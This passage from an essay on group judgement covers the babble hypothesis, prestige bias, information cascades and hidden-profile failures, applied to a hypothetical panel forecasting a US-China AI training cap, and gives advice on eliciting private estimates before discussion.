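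Psychologists call the idea that quantity of talk makes someone a leader the *babble hypothesis*, and LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025) describes the effect as well established. *Testing the Babble Hypothesis* (MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues, 2020) found that speaking time still predicted who emerged as leader after allowing for intelligence, personality and gender. These controls matter because clever or outgoing people might both talk more and lead better. One of the team wrote in Fisher College of Business's *Speaking Time and Leadership* that even counterproductive talk may give an impression of good leadership if there is enough of it.

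However, a chair who gives everyone equal speaking time may not get them equal credit. In the same research, men received on average one more vote as leader than women, according to the World Economic Forum's *People who speak more are more likely to be considered leaders* (2021). *Signaling with babble*, a newer study by Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues, suggests that such gaps may come from how listeners interpret a person's talk as well as from how much that person says.

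Talking time can also rival formal rank as a predictor of who is seen as a leader. *Communication style drives emergent leadership attribution in virtual teams* (Rennie, Prieur and Platt, 2023) studied 16 members of a student medical club, whose positions ranged from new member to president. The students met on Zoom in changing groups of four, solved a problem and each named a leader. In the model that best fitted the 192 choices, someone with ten percentage points more of the talking time had about twice the odds of being chosen. One step up a nine-point scale of club rank raised the odds by about a third. The sample was tiny. A student club is also much less hierarchical than a meeting between a foundation and the people it funds, so rank probably matters more in AI safety strategy meetings.

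The people who talked most in that study focused more on the correct option, and the groups that reached the right answer had divided the talking less equally than the others. In pairs where experimenters secretly gave one student better information, that student tended to speak more. So how much someone talks partly reflects what they know, but it also depends a good deal on temperament.

Visible behaviour can also reveal something about intelligence. In *Appearing Smart*, Nora Murphy (2007) filmed people in conversation and asked some of them to try to seem intelligent. Strangers who watched the videos thought these people cleverer than the others, but their conversation partners did not. The most useful cue was looking at the other person while speaking. People with higher measured IQs did this more, observers rated people who did it as more intelligent, and people trying to seem intelligent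 could do it on purpose. That makes it a poor cue to rely on once people know about it. But observers judged the IQs of the people who were trying to seem intelligent more accurately than those of the rest, so the effort to impress did not hide real differences in intelligence.

PsyPost's *intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* describes a study, mostly of university students watching short videos, in which more intelligent judges were more accurate, while empathy and openness made no difference. This finding is of limited use for choosing a panel, because general intelligence is a poor guide to who knows specifics such as how long ratification takes, and it is easier to be impartial about a stranger on video than about a former employer.

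### Fame among experts

Experts might be expected to see past manner and reputation when they have written work in front of them. Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and Novice*, tested whether they do. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper which a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher had really written together. Some reviewers saw only the laureate's name, some saw only the junior author's, and some saw none. The shares who recommended rejection were:

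| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Little-known researcher | 65% |

Showing reviewers the laureate's name cut rejections by 25 percentage points compared with showing no name, while showing the unknown author's name raised them by 17. More people also agreed to review the paper when the invitation named the laureate. That could have distorted the comparison, so Huber's team sent some invitations without a name and revealed one only after the person had accepted.

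The reviewers let the author's name replace much of the work of reading the paper. Some reliance on a name is reasonable, because a reviewer cannot check every calculation, and a long record of sound work is a reason to expect that the unchecked ones are right. But these reviewers had the whole argument to read, and switching from the well-known name to the unknown one still nearly tripled the chance of rejection. The unknown author did worse even than an anonymous one, although an unfamiliar name is very little evidence of a paper's quality. A strategy memo from Eli would probably face a larger handicap, because a panel discussing treaties has less to check than a reviewer has.

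Reputation can be a poor guide to who gives accurate answers. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Mark Burgman and colleagues (2011) asked groups of scientific experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions, then compared the predictions with the results. The experts largely agreed about who was best, but their rankings did not predict performance well.

When the experts in Burgman's groups agreed on who was best, it was mostly because they were looking at the same signs, such as seniority, publications and a confident manner. This is troubling for panel organisers, because one who asks six specialists for the best person on a subject and hears the same name four times will feel reassured.

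Everyone in those groups had already qualified as an expert, so the study compared good experts with slightly better ones and doesn't show that expertise is an illusion. Among professional basketball players, height is a weak guide to who scores most, but a team that ignored height when recruiting from the general public would lose a lot of games. Standing may likewise be good for telling a treaty specialist from a passer-by and bad for choosing among five treaty specialists.

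### When prestige is a fair signal

In *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White made the best-known case for following prestigious people. Humans learn most of what they know from others, and a learner gains by copying the most skilled person available. Skilled people have no particular reason to let learners stay close, so learners offer respect and favours in exchange for access. A newcomer who cannot yet tell a good hunter from a mediocre one can look at whom others treat with respect. Prestige in this sense is deference that people give freely because they want to learn from someone. Henrich and Gil-White contrast it with dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it.

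Cheng (2013) studied groups of strangers doing the same Moon survival exercise that Bianchi and Walker described to their participants. People who came across as dominant and people who came across as prestigious both gained influence over the group's answer. An observer therefore can't tell from someone's influence alone whether it comes from dominance or prestige. In a field where a few funders support many organisations, people may both admire a funder's judgement and fear their control over money, and the funder may not know why people agree with them.

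The argument from prestige depends on how the first admirers found out who was skilled. A village can see which hunters bring home meat, and a programmer's code runs or crashes. Strategists seldom face such a test, and without one, later admirers are mostly copying earlier ones. A strategist can still earn a good reputation on related questions whose answers become known. If Ana has often correctly predicted which companies would sign a voluntary pledge, the panel has some reason to trust her on which governments will sign a treaty, but hardly any to trust her on whether an inspector could detect a hidden training run.

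Groups can be good at finding out who is right. In a classic logic puzzle, four cards show, for example, E, K, 4 and 7, and a person has to say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that 9% of students working alone chose the right cards, but 75% of groups did. A group needs only one or two members who see why the 7 matters, because once they explain it, the others can see it too.

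Bang and Frith (2017) review several such successes in *Making better decisions in groups*. They suggest that members first judge who is reliable by rough markers, such as seniority and confidence, and that discussion lets them correct those judgments by examining the evidence behind each opinion. When people argue their case, listeners generally give more weight to a good argument than to a confident assertion. This is a serious objection to the more pessimistic experiments, in which participants often saw a partner's answer but never heard the reasons for it.

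Bang and Frith limit this praise to small groups without time pressure. Anderson and Kilduff's teams had problems with definite answers, but they were competing for a prize against the clock, and they rarely got past the first suggestion. A problem also has to let the person who is right prove it. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, listed four conditions:

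- The group agrees on a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic.
- It has enough information to reach the answer.
- Members who are wrong know enough to recognise the right answer when they see it.
- Members who are right have the ability, time and motivation to explain it.

The panel's overall question fails the first two. There is no agreed method for turning facts about diplomacy into a probability, and the information available today would not settle it. Some of the smaller questions within it do much better. Chloe can show everyone the dates on which earlier treaties opened for signature and came into force. Dev can explain which signs of a large training run an inspector could measure, and a sceptic can ask for an example. On those points the panel can rely on open discussion, because whoever is right has a fair chance of persuading the others, whatever their rank. Nobody can demonstrate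 how far a minister's private remarks should move the estimate, so the panel is likely to rely on status there instead.

So breaking up the question is useful even if nobody multiplies the parts back together. When a group spends an hour on "Will there be a binding limit?", status can influence the discussion throughout. If it first spends forty minutes on verification and ratification, it has facts to work from when it reaches the part that depends on judgement.

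### Whom to invite

It makes sense to choose members by asking who could answer each of the smaller questions. The panel's definition of a binding limit requires both the United States and China to take part, but none of the five members knows how Beijing makes decisions about AI. An organiser who started from a list of respected people in AI safety could easily have missed this, because all five are good choices from such a list. The organiser should find someone who studies Chinese politics before worrying about which of the five is most distinguished.

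That person will probably come from outside the field, and there is also a statistical reason to want outsiders. Suppose that each of the five members' errors has a variance of 1, and that the correlation between their errors is 0.5, as it might be for people who read the same forums. The error of their average then has a variance of 0.60. Adding another such insider would reduce this only to 0.58, while adding an equally accurate member whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs would reduce it to 0.44.

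The outsider can be much less accurate than the insiders and still be the better choice. If the outsider's own error has variance v, the variance of the six-person average is (25 × 0.60 + v)/36. Setting this equal to the 0.58 that a sixth insider would achieve gives v = 6, so the outsider's typical error could be about 2.4 times as large as an insider's before the insider became the better choice. This assumes that the outsider's errors are independent of the insiders' errors. A trade lawyer who has read one newspaper article on AI may share the article's mistakes with everyone else who read it.

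Inviting outsiders has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Somebody has to explain the subject to them, and they may spend the first half-hour on an objection that everyone else dealt with years ago, though occasionally dealt with badly. A short briefing beforehand can help, but one written by Ana's staff would pass on Ana's assumptions along with the vocabulary. Because Burgman's experts agreed so readily on the wrong people, it is better to ask insiders "Who disagrees with you about this and is worth listening to?" than to ask simply for the best person. The first question should produce a more varied list. If a candidate has a record of accurate predictions on questions that have since been settled, that is better evidence than any recommendation.

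Researchers disagree about how much a group's performance depends on how its members treat one another. Hopkin, in *Groups with Good Social Skills Outperform the Merely Smart*, reported an experiment in which groups of two to five people who interacted well did better than groups whose members had higher individual intelligence scores. But Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, found that members' intelligence accounted for nearly all the differences between groups. Neither result gives much reason to invite a brilliant person who constantly interrupts, since people meet to draw on one another's knowledge.

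Adding members to a panel soon brings little new information. If the correlation between members' errors is 0.2, going from five people to ten adds the equivalent of less than one independent opinion and halves the average share of the talking time. In a ninety-minute meeting, ten people would average nine minutes each, and some would get less. Five to seven members is a sensible size for discussion. An organiser who wants twenty estimates can collect the rest in writing.

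Bang and Frith describe studies of skin and breast cancer diagnosis in which the majority verdict of several independent doctors was more accurate than the best individual doctor. Similarly, a panel with three good treaty specialists who work separately may not need the most eminent one. The doctors were judging images that had a correct diagnosis and had not discussed them, so the finding is much stronger evidence for inviting several competent people than for having them discuss the question together.

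If Ana stays away, the panel loses what she learned from ministers and company heads. Her view will still influence the discussion, because Ben, Dev and Eli have all adopted her 5% figure. People who try to guess what an absent founder thinks may defer to a cruder version of her opinion, and she won't be there to correct it.

If she attends, everyone will adjust to her, including Ben, who works for her and can hardly tell a room of strangers that his boss is wrong. Telling her to keep an open mind will not help much, because the others are the ones adjusting. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy stayed away from some of his advisers' meetings so that they would argue more freely. His brother Robert, who attended, thought there was less real give and take when the president was in the room. That is one participant's memory, and Kennedy could stay away because his advisers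 already had the same intelligence reports he did.

Some of Ana's information isn't written down, so the panel should treat her as a witness. She can write a memo on what the ministers told her, with dates and as much detail as confidentiality allows, answer questions at the start of the meeting, and leave before anyone discusses the probability. The memo should separate what she heard from what she concluded, because Chloe can compare "the minister said that parliament would never accept inspections" with other cases but could only copy an estimate of 5%. Ben can stay for his knowledge of training methods, and he will find it easier to disagree with Ana once she has gone.

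If Ana leaves, the group may miss a connection she would have noticed during the discussion and nobody thought to ask her about. If she is the best judge in the group, the panel's estimate will also be worse without hers, but she can give it in writing, like everyone else. Her absence matters even less if she is also the person who will act on the answer, because she can read the panel's reasons afterwards and question its members one at a time.

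## Collecting judgements before anyone speaks

Ana can write down her estimate without swaying the others, as long as they have already written theirs. If they see her 5% first, each of them has to decide how much of their own view to keep, and the panel's figures will depend on who went first. This can badly distort the figures even among sensible people who feel no pressure to please anyone.

### How two early choices can settle the rest

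*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose one after another between the same two options. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better option, and each person gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. People see earlier choices but not the hints behind them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own hint.

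The first person follows their own hint. The second does too, because their hint either agrees with the first or cancels it and leaves a tie. Their choices therefore reveal their hints. If both chose A and the third person's hint points to B, the third person knows of two hints for A and one for B, which makes A 70% likely to be right, so they sensibly choose A. The fourth person can work out that the third would have chosen A whatever their hint, so the third choice adds no information. The fourth person is then in the same position as the third, as is everyone after them, so an information cascade has begun.

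The first two hints are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they conflict, and the third person starts afresh. So when a cascade begins, the chance that it is wrong is 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%. By the time six people have chosen, there is a 93% chance that a cascade has begun, and a thousand more followers would not make it more reliable. If 25 people voted separately, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. A majority of five separate voters would be wrong about 16% of the time, so a queue, however long, is only about as reliable as five people voting separately.

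In the original paper, people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. A second person whose hint conflicts with the first person's choice therefore copies that choice half the time, so two matching choices may rest on a single hint. This raises the share of wrong cascades to about 25%.

A slightly better-informed first person can also make the group less accurate. Suppose the first person's hint is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Everyone else should then ignore their own hint and copy the first person, so the whole group is wrong 29% of the time. If the first person's hint is right only 69% of the time, the second person trusts their own hint instead, later people learn from both, and the error rate falls to about 20%. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be best for the least informed to choose first and the best informed last, though they doubt that a group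 would arrive at this order by itself. A chair can easily set the order, and can also follow their suggestion of keeping the early choices hidden until a number of people have chosen.

Cascades are easy to overturn because they rest on little evidence. If people choose in turn, each with a private hint that is right 75% of the time, and toss a coin when the evidence is tied, a long queue settles on the right option 81% of the time. If an average of ten extra hints, each no better than a private one, become public over 1,000 choices, the figure rises to 98%. A chair who suspects that a group has fallen into line should therefore look for new evidence instead of asking more people who have heard the consensus.

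Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns containing different mixtures of balls. Each participant privately drew a ball from one of the urns without knowing which, publicly predicted which urn it was, and earned money for a correct prediction. Cascades formed in most of the periods in which the early predictions leaned far enough one way. Participants had no status cues to defer to, and everyone knew how informative a ball was. In a meeting, people have to guess how good one another's information is, and they may judge it by fame.

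The model applies when people choose between two options and give no reasons. If people can choose from a continuous range, later people can usually work out what earlier ones knew, and the group tends towards the right answer. So a panel that states percentages is already better off than one that votes yes or no. But if Dev says 10% after Ana has said 5%, listeners can work out his private view only if they know how much her answer changed his.

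### What happens when people see one another's numbers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) seated 144 students in separate cubicles, in groups of 12. Each student answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006, five times each. Between answers, students saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing, depending on the question. They could not talk and were paid only for accuracy.

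Students who saw others' estimates gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The range of answers also shifted so that the truth lay nearer its edge, which made the range less useful to anyone relying on the group.

The individual students probably did gain something. For any set of estimates, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose two people guess 60 and 100 when the truth is 90. Their squared errors are 900 and 100, which average 500. The variance of the guesses is 400, and the squared error of their average, 80, is 100. If both now move to 80, the average individual squared error falls from 500 to 100, but the group's average is still 80. A later reanalysis of the Zurich data found that individual errors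 had shrunk. Looking at other people's answers can therefore help people improve their own, but a chair who wants to learn from the group should record everyone's first answer before anyone sees the others'.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) replied with a larger experiment, in which 1,360 people recruited online estimated quantities such as the calories in a photographed meal. Participants worked in networks of 40 and could revise their answers after seeing the average answer of the people they were linked to. When everyone had the same number of links, the group's average became more accurate, because people with good first answers tended to revise them less and so pulled the others towards their answers. When one person had far more links than anyone else, the average was as likely to get worse as better, depending on whether that person's first answer pulled the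 others towards the truth. Becker's team thought the Zurich experiment had been too small to detect the improvement they found. But when Becker later ran a similar experiment with financial forecasts, individuals became more accurate while the group's average barely changed.

The distribution of the first estimates may explain part of the disagreement. In Zurich the average first answer for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the truth was 184, because a few people guessed far too high. Giving one randomly chosen person more influence over such a group often helps, since that person is unlikely to have made one of the extreme guesses. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Concentrated influence tended to help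 when the first estimates had a long tail of extreme values, and equal influence worked better when they did not. Extreme guesses are less of a problem for the panel, because nobody can give a probability above 100%. Ana also wouldn't be a randomly chosen centre of influence, since people would follow her because she is famous.

Discussing answers may help more than exchanging numbers. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), had a crowd of more than 5,000 people answer general-knowledge questions alone, then discuss some of them in groups of five, for a minute each, and agree on an answer. Averaging the answers of four groups gave a better estimate than averaging those of thousands of individuals. People could give reasons, and because the groups were separate, one group's mistake did not spread to the others. Navajas and colleagues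 limited the claim to questions where it is easy to judge whether an answer is right. The date of a treaty, for example, is harder to judge than the height of a tower. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that when members could see what others had answered, groups easily went wrong on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Participants who first admitted they were unsure learned more than those who began confidently wrong.

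These experiments differ most in whether people commit to a private answer first. Participants in the Zurich, Becker and Navajas experiments did. Their groups' averages improved or changed little, except in Becker's networks centred on one person, where they got worse about as often as they got better. The urn participants spoke in turn without first recording an answer. Frey and van de Rijt, in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, tested this second arrangement on questions with two possible answers. Seeing earlier participants' answers made individuals more accurate on average, but it also made majorities wrong more often. In longer online sequences, groups eventually recovered from early mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones.

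Most of these participants were students or members of the public answering trivia, and experts judging work in their own field may behave differently. In *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019), Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues had 277 medical-school faculty members score early-stage research proposals, then showed them invented scores attributed to other, anonymous reviewers. Women changed their scores 13% more often than men, and the most highly cited reviewers changed theirs 24% less often than the rest. So even in writing, among strangers, some experts kept their first opinions more often than others did, and there is no reason to think those opinions were more accurate.

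*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), by Jacqueline Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, reports two similar experiments in real grant competitions. Reviewers who saw scores harsher than their own changed their scores more than reviewers who saw kinder ones. The panel may not show the same imbalance, because a low probability is not a bad mark. If it does, Ana's 5% would shift the others' estimates more than an equally famous optimist's 40%.

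### Wording the question

In 1951 American intelligence officers wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Bang and Frith recount that one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Numbers solve this problem only if everybody is putting a number on the same event. The panel has already defined its terms, so it can write the question out:

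> What is the probability that, on 31 December 2030, an agreement is in force that legally binds at least the United States and China and caps the training of the most capable AI models?

To check the sentence, the panel can ask someone outside it for outcomes that would leave them unsure whether the answer was yes. They might suggest a cap so high that no company ever reaches it, or an agreement that China has announced it will leave but has not yet left. The panel should decide now that both count, and name somebody to rule on anything it has not foreseen. Otherwise Dev and Ben may spend half an hour arguing about diplomacy when they disagree about what counts as a cap.

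The wording of a question can change people's answers before they hear any new facts. Chloe had reached 5% by looking at how long large treaties take to come into force. The written question would also count an agreement between just two countries, which can take effect quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and it was in force by June 1988. Eli had been pessimistic because officials argue for months over definitions, but a cap could use their existing definition of a restricted chip. Ben still expects cheaper training methods to make any cap useless, but realises that the question would count the cap anyway.

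Some strategy questions, such as whether a foundation should spend more on treaty work, cannot be answered with a probability, because a percentage for "we should spend more" would hide disagreements about values. The panel can still ask for probabilities of events that matter to the answer, such as whether a particular government will fund inspection research within two years, and debate openly how valuable those events would be.

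### Running the collection

A few days before the meeting, someone other than Ana or her staff should send every member the same short collection of evidence, including Singapore's proposal, the relevant treaty dates, and Ana's memo on what ministers told her. It should leave out other people's forecasts, however eminent the forecasters, because reading a forecast can bias members as much as hearing one. Anyone who wants to see the forecasts can have them after handing in their own.

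Each member then answers four questions alone:

1. What is your best estimate, before giving any weight to what you think the others believe?
2. Within what range would you expect that estimate to fall if you spent another week on the question?
3. What are your two or three main reasons, and which of them do you know at first hand?
4. What would change your mind?

The range distinguishes Eli's 25%, which might become 10% or 40% after a week's reading, from a 25% that would hardly change. The reasons are at least as important as the number, because the chair can use them to decide what to discuss. A member with no view can leave the number blank, since nobody reading the table could tell a made-up figure from a considered one.

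The answers should go to someone who has no estimate to defend and does not report to Ana. This matters especially for Ben. In Solomon Asch's experiment, students judged the lengths of lines aloud after seven actors had given the same wrong answer. According to Bang and Frith, the students went along with the actors about 40% of the time despite privately knowing better. The urn participants who ignored their own evidence had a reason to think they were wrong, but most of Asch's students could see that they were right. Writing the answers in private protects the panel against both kinds of conformity.

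The collector should show all the estimates and reasons at once, after every member has finished, even if this means a ten-minute wait. Whether to attach names is a separate choice, but people may put less effort into anonymous answers because nobody can trace the work to them.

Once everybody has seen the estimates, speaking order matters less, but it still affects which reasons get a proper hearing. Chairs often ask the people with the highest and lowest estimates to begin. On this panel that would give Ana one of the first two turns, so the chair should call on Chloe first, then Eli, Dev, Ben and finally Ana. If Ana has left, the chair can read her written reasons last.

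Speaking last can also be an advantage, since Ana could answer everyone without anyone answering her. The chair should therefore let the others reply to her, then collect a second set of private estimates and keep both sets.

Writing down a number can make people reluctant to change it. Bang and Frith note that people who have committed to a position often spend their time justifying it. Calling the first set of judgements a draft may help a little, as may asking members what changed their minds rather than whether they still agree with their first answer. The exercise takes perhaps an hour per person, which is too long for choosing a venue but very little for deciding where millions of dollars should go. The Delphi method extends this to several anonymous rounds.

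### The panel's two sets of estimates

Suppose the panel follows this procedure and the private estimates average 18%. In another version of the meeting, Ana first says "about 5%" and explains why, and then the others give their figures aloud.

| Member | Private estimate | Estimate after Ana speaks first | Share of the distance to 5% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 5% | – |
| Ben | 10% | 7% | 60% |
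| Chloe | 30% | 12% | 72% |
| Dev | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Eli | 25% | 8% | 85% |
| Mean | 18% | 8.4% | |

In the second meeting, each person has kept part of their own view and moved towards someone more experienced. That feels reasonable, and nobody has lied, but the average has fallen by more than half. Ana's opinion has one fifth of the weight in the private set. The average in the second set is equivalent to giving her 79% of the weight and sharing the remaining 21% among the other four.

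The second set also looks like better evidence than it is. Estimates between 5% and 12% suggest that the panel broadly agrees, while estimates between 5% and 30% show that there is something to argue about. Copying has pushed the correlation between the members' errors in the effective-number formula towards 1. A foundation that would fund research on inspections if the chance of a treaty were above 10% would do so after the first meeting but not after the second. It couldn't correct the second set either, because nobody recorded how much each person had changed their estimate.

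The order of the estimates has also changed. Eli, the newest member, had the second-highest private figure, but after Ana speaks he is below Dev. His point about the existing chip definition might never come up, since after saying 8% he has little reason to explain why the answer might be 25%. Ana loses out too, because she might have raised her own estimate if she had first heard that a two-country treaty can come into force within months.

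Some moves towards Ana would be right. If she reports that a minister has ruled out foreign inspectors, and Dev's 20% depended on inspections, Dev should come down a long way. Chloe might come down less, because some arms treaties have relied on satellites instead. People persuaded by a fact move by different amounts, depending on how much their own reasoning relied on it, while people persuaded by Ana's name are more likely to move according to their rank, as Eli did.

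Members should also move towards Ana's estimate if she is a much better forecaster on questions like this one. Weighting independent estimates by their accuracy would give her 79% of the weight only if her typical error were about a quarter of each colleague's. If it were half of theirs, she would get 50%, and the panel's figure would be about 13%. A long record of resolved forecasts could justify either weight, but having founded a well-known organisation could not. Her colleagues should record their own estimates first and then make the adjustment openly, so that anyone who trusts her less can undo it.

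## Why groups miss what only one member knows

Private estimates stop Ana's 5% from pulling down everyone else's figure, but they don't help when every member has honestly reached the same wrong answer. This can happen in a hidden profile if the facts everyone knows point to the worse option. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on such cases.

### Eighteen facts and two strategies

Suppose a foundation can fund one of two projects. Strategy A is research into how inspectors could detect a large training run. Strategy B is a campaign to persuade governments to sign the convention that Singapore proposed. The foundation asks Chloe, Dev and Eli to choose. Ana and Ben are absent, so nobody in the room is famous or anyone's boss. The facts below are invented, and all are equally important.

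| Who knows it | Strategy A: inspection research | Strategy B: campaign for the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Against: results will take years; few engineers can do the work; no government has promised to use it | For: ministers have just praised the idea; a charity is ready to run the campaign; it could start next month |
| Only Chloe | For: earlier treaty talks stalled for lack of ways to inspect; the methods would also suit a two-country treaty | Against: the draft contains no cap; large states can take a decade to ratify |
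| Only Dev | For: a prototype detector works; a cloud company has offered a test site | Against: the draft would miss training split across several sites; companies could comply without changing anything |
| Only Eli | For: export officials want to try the tools; they already have a definition of a restricted chip | Against: the ministry in charge has no staff to spare; another donor already pays for lobbying there |

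Counting the points for and against each strategy gives these scores:

| Points for and against | Chloe | Dev | Eli | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 6 to 3 |
| Strategy B | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 | 3 to 6 |

The numbers follow an example in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* by Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018). Each member sees more facts against A than for it, and more for B than against it, so all three prefer B. Anyone with all eighteen facts would prefer A by a wide margin.

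The group would pick B by a show of hands, a secret ballot or an average of private scores. The members would probably feel confident too, since three people had reached the same conclusion without consulting one another. But each of them had considered ten facts, six of which were common to all three, so their errors were correlated.

A few facts would be enough to change their minds. Chloe needs to hear only three of the eight that Dev and Eli hold between them. If Dev mentions the prototype and the loophole for split training, and Eli mentions the officials who want to try the tools, her score becomes 4 to 3 for A and 3 to 3 for B. An hour's conversation should be long enough to share these facts, but groups in experiments usually don't share enough to change their minds.

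### Stasser and Titus's experiment

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked 228 psychology students to choose a student president from three invented candidates. Each student read about the candidates, privately noted a preference, and then discussed the choice in a group of four. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. Other students had rated the points beforehand, so "best" meant having the most qualities students wanted in a president.

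Some groups received every fact about every candidate. In the others, each member read all four of candidate A's bad points but only two of A's eight good ones. In some of these groups, the facts made B look best to everyone. In the rest, two members received facts that favoured B and two received facts that favoured C. Stasser and Titus expected this disagreement to make the members search harder. They also told all the students that others in their group might know things they did not.

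| What members had read | Individuals preferring A before discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% of 18 |
| Split facts, all favouring B | 25% | 24% of 21 |
| Split facts, half favouring B and half C | 21% | 12% of 17 |

When the facts were split among a group's members, 18% of groups chose candidate A, the best one, though each group's members together had all the facts they needed. Disagreement over whether to choose B or C did not help. All seven successful groups included at least two members who had preferred A from the start, so there is little sign that any group discovered through discussion that A was best.

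Discussion made matters slightly worse. When every member's facts favoured B, individual support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards. Stasser and Titus also had students write down what they could remember, both before and after discussion. Afterwards, members of groups with split facts remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already read. They did not remember significantly more of its bad points, which others in the group could have told them.

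These students were equals, and none had a reputation to protect. Whatever status does to a meeting comes on top of this failure.

### How general the failure is

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies. Groups whose members each had only part of the information were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Groups did better when they mentioned a larger proportion of the facts that not every member had been given.

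*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups, including many that did not use hidden profiles. Groups that shared more information tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.42 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.50 for sharing facts that only one member had known, and 0.32 for talking openly in general. It was only 0.21 in the eight studies that measured performance by objective results, such as profits or scores in a simulation. These correlations also can't establish that sharing improved performance, because groups shared more when more of their members could have found the answer alone.

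Their review also supports the idea that groups dwell on what everyone knows. Across 23 studies, the preference for discussing shared facts had a correlation of 0.69, where equal time for shared and unshared facts would have given about 0. The correlation was 0.86 in the four studies where nobody could prove an answer right, as is true of most strategy questions, though four studies is not many. Mixed teams tended to share less information than teams whose members resembled one another, even though they have more to gain from sharing, which is a problem for an organiser who has invited an outsider for fresh information.

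Torsten Reimer and colleagues combined 45 effects from 20 publications and found that groups were biased toward discussing shared facts, but less than the team had expected. The bias was weaker when groups had few options to choose from or less than half an hour to talk, and weaker in hidden-profile tasks than in tasks with equally attractive options.

This conflicts less with the other reviews than it seems to, because one measure covers what groups discuss and the other covers what they decide. A group might spend a reasonable part of its discussion on unshared facts and still choose the wrong option if its members forget or disbelieve those facts. Several explanations of the failure depend on this difference, and they suggest different remedies.

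### Who can mention a fact

The simplest explanation is that a shared fact has more chances of coming up. Suppose every member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact known to only one member then comes up 30% of the time, whatever the group's size. A fact known to all three members of a group comes up unless all three fail to mention it, so its chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. That chance rises to 83% with five members and 97% with ten.

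Chloe, Dev and Eli would therefore mention about four of the six shared facts and between three and four of the twelve unshared ones. Every shared fact favours B while every unshared fact favours A, so a tally of the facts mentioned would still put B slightly ahead, even though the calculation assumes that nobody is biased, timid or careless. A would overtake B only if each member had more than a 38% chance of mentioning each fact they knew.

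In Stasser and Titus's model, people also tend to remember and mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Chloe prefers B, so she may forget about the missing cap while explaining how soon the campaign could start.

### Defending a first choice

Too little sharing does not fully explain why groups choose badly, because people can choose badly even when they have all the facts. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) had students work alone to choose a professor from three candidates. Some read one member's list of facts, named a favourite, then received the lists of two supposed colleagues and made a final choice. Only 25% of these students chose the best candidate, although they had every fact and nobody had pressured them.

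Other students read the same three lists together, without naming a favourite first, and 78% of them were right. When a single list gave each fact once, 87% were right. Having a first preference therefore accounted for most of the loss in accuracy. Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that people check a fact more carefully when it contradicts what they think, and so find more faults in it. People can do this without meaning to cheat. Eli may ask whether Dev's prototype would work outside a laboratory, though he never asked whether the charity was ready to run the campaign.

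In the same experiment, only one of 15 real three-person groups solved the hidden profile. To see how much of that failure a first preference could explain, Faulmüller and colleagues imagined groups in which each member had a 25% chance of being right after hearing everything. If such groups decided by majority, they would need two or three members who were right:

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 0.16

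So 16% of the groups would succeed, which is not significantly different from one in 15. Even if members shared everything and a single member who was right could always persuade the others, only 58% (1 − 0.75³) would succeed. These figures are rough because the 25% comes from four students out of 16. The first list was also labeled "your information", and people tend to rate information more highly when they regard it as their own.

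This is another drawback of collecting private judgements first. Skipping the written estimates would not remove the problem, because members who have read about a question usually arrive with a view anyway. Including as many of the members' unshared facts as possible in the evidence they receive beforehand would help more.

### Approval and repetition

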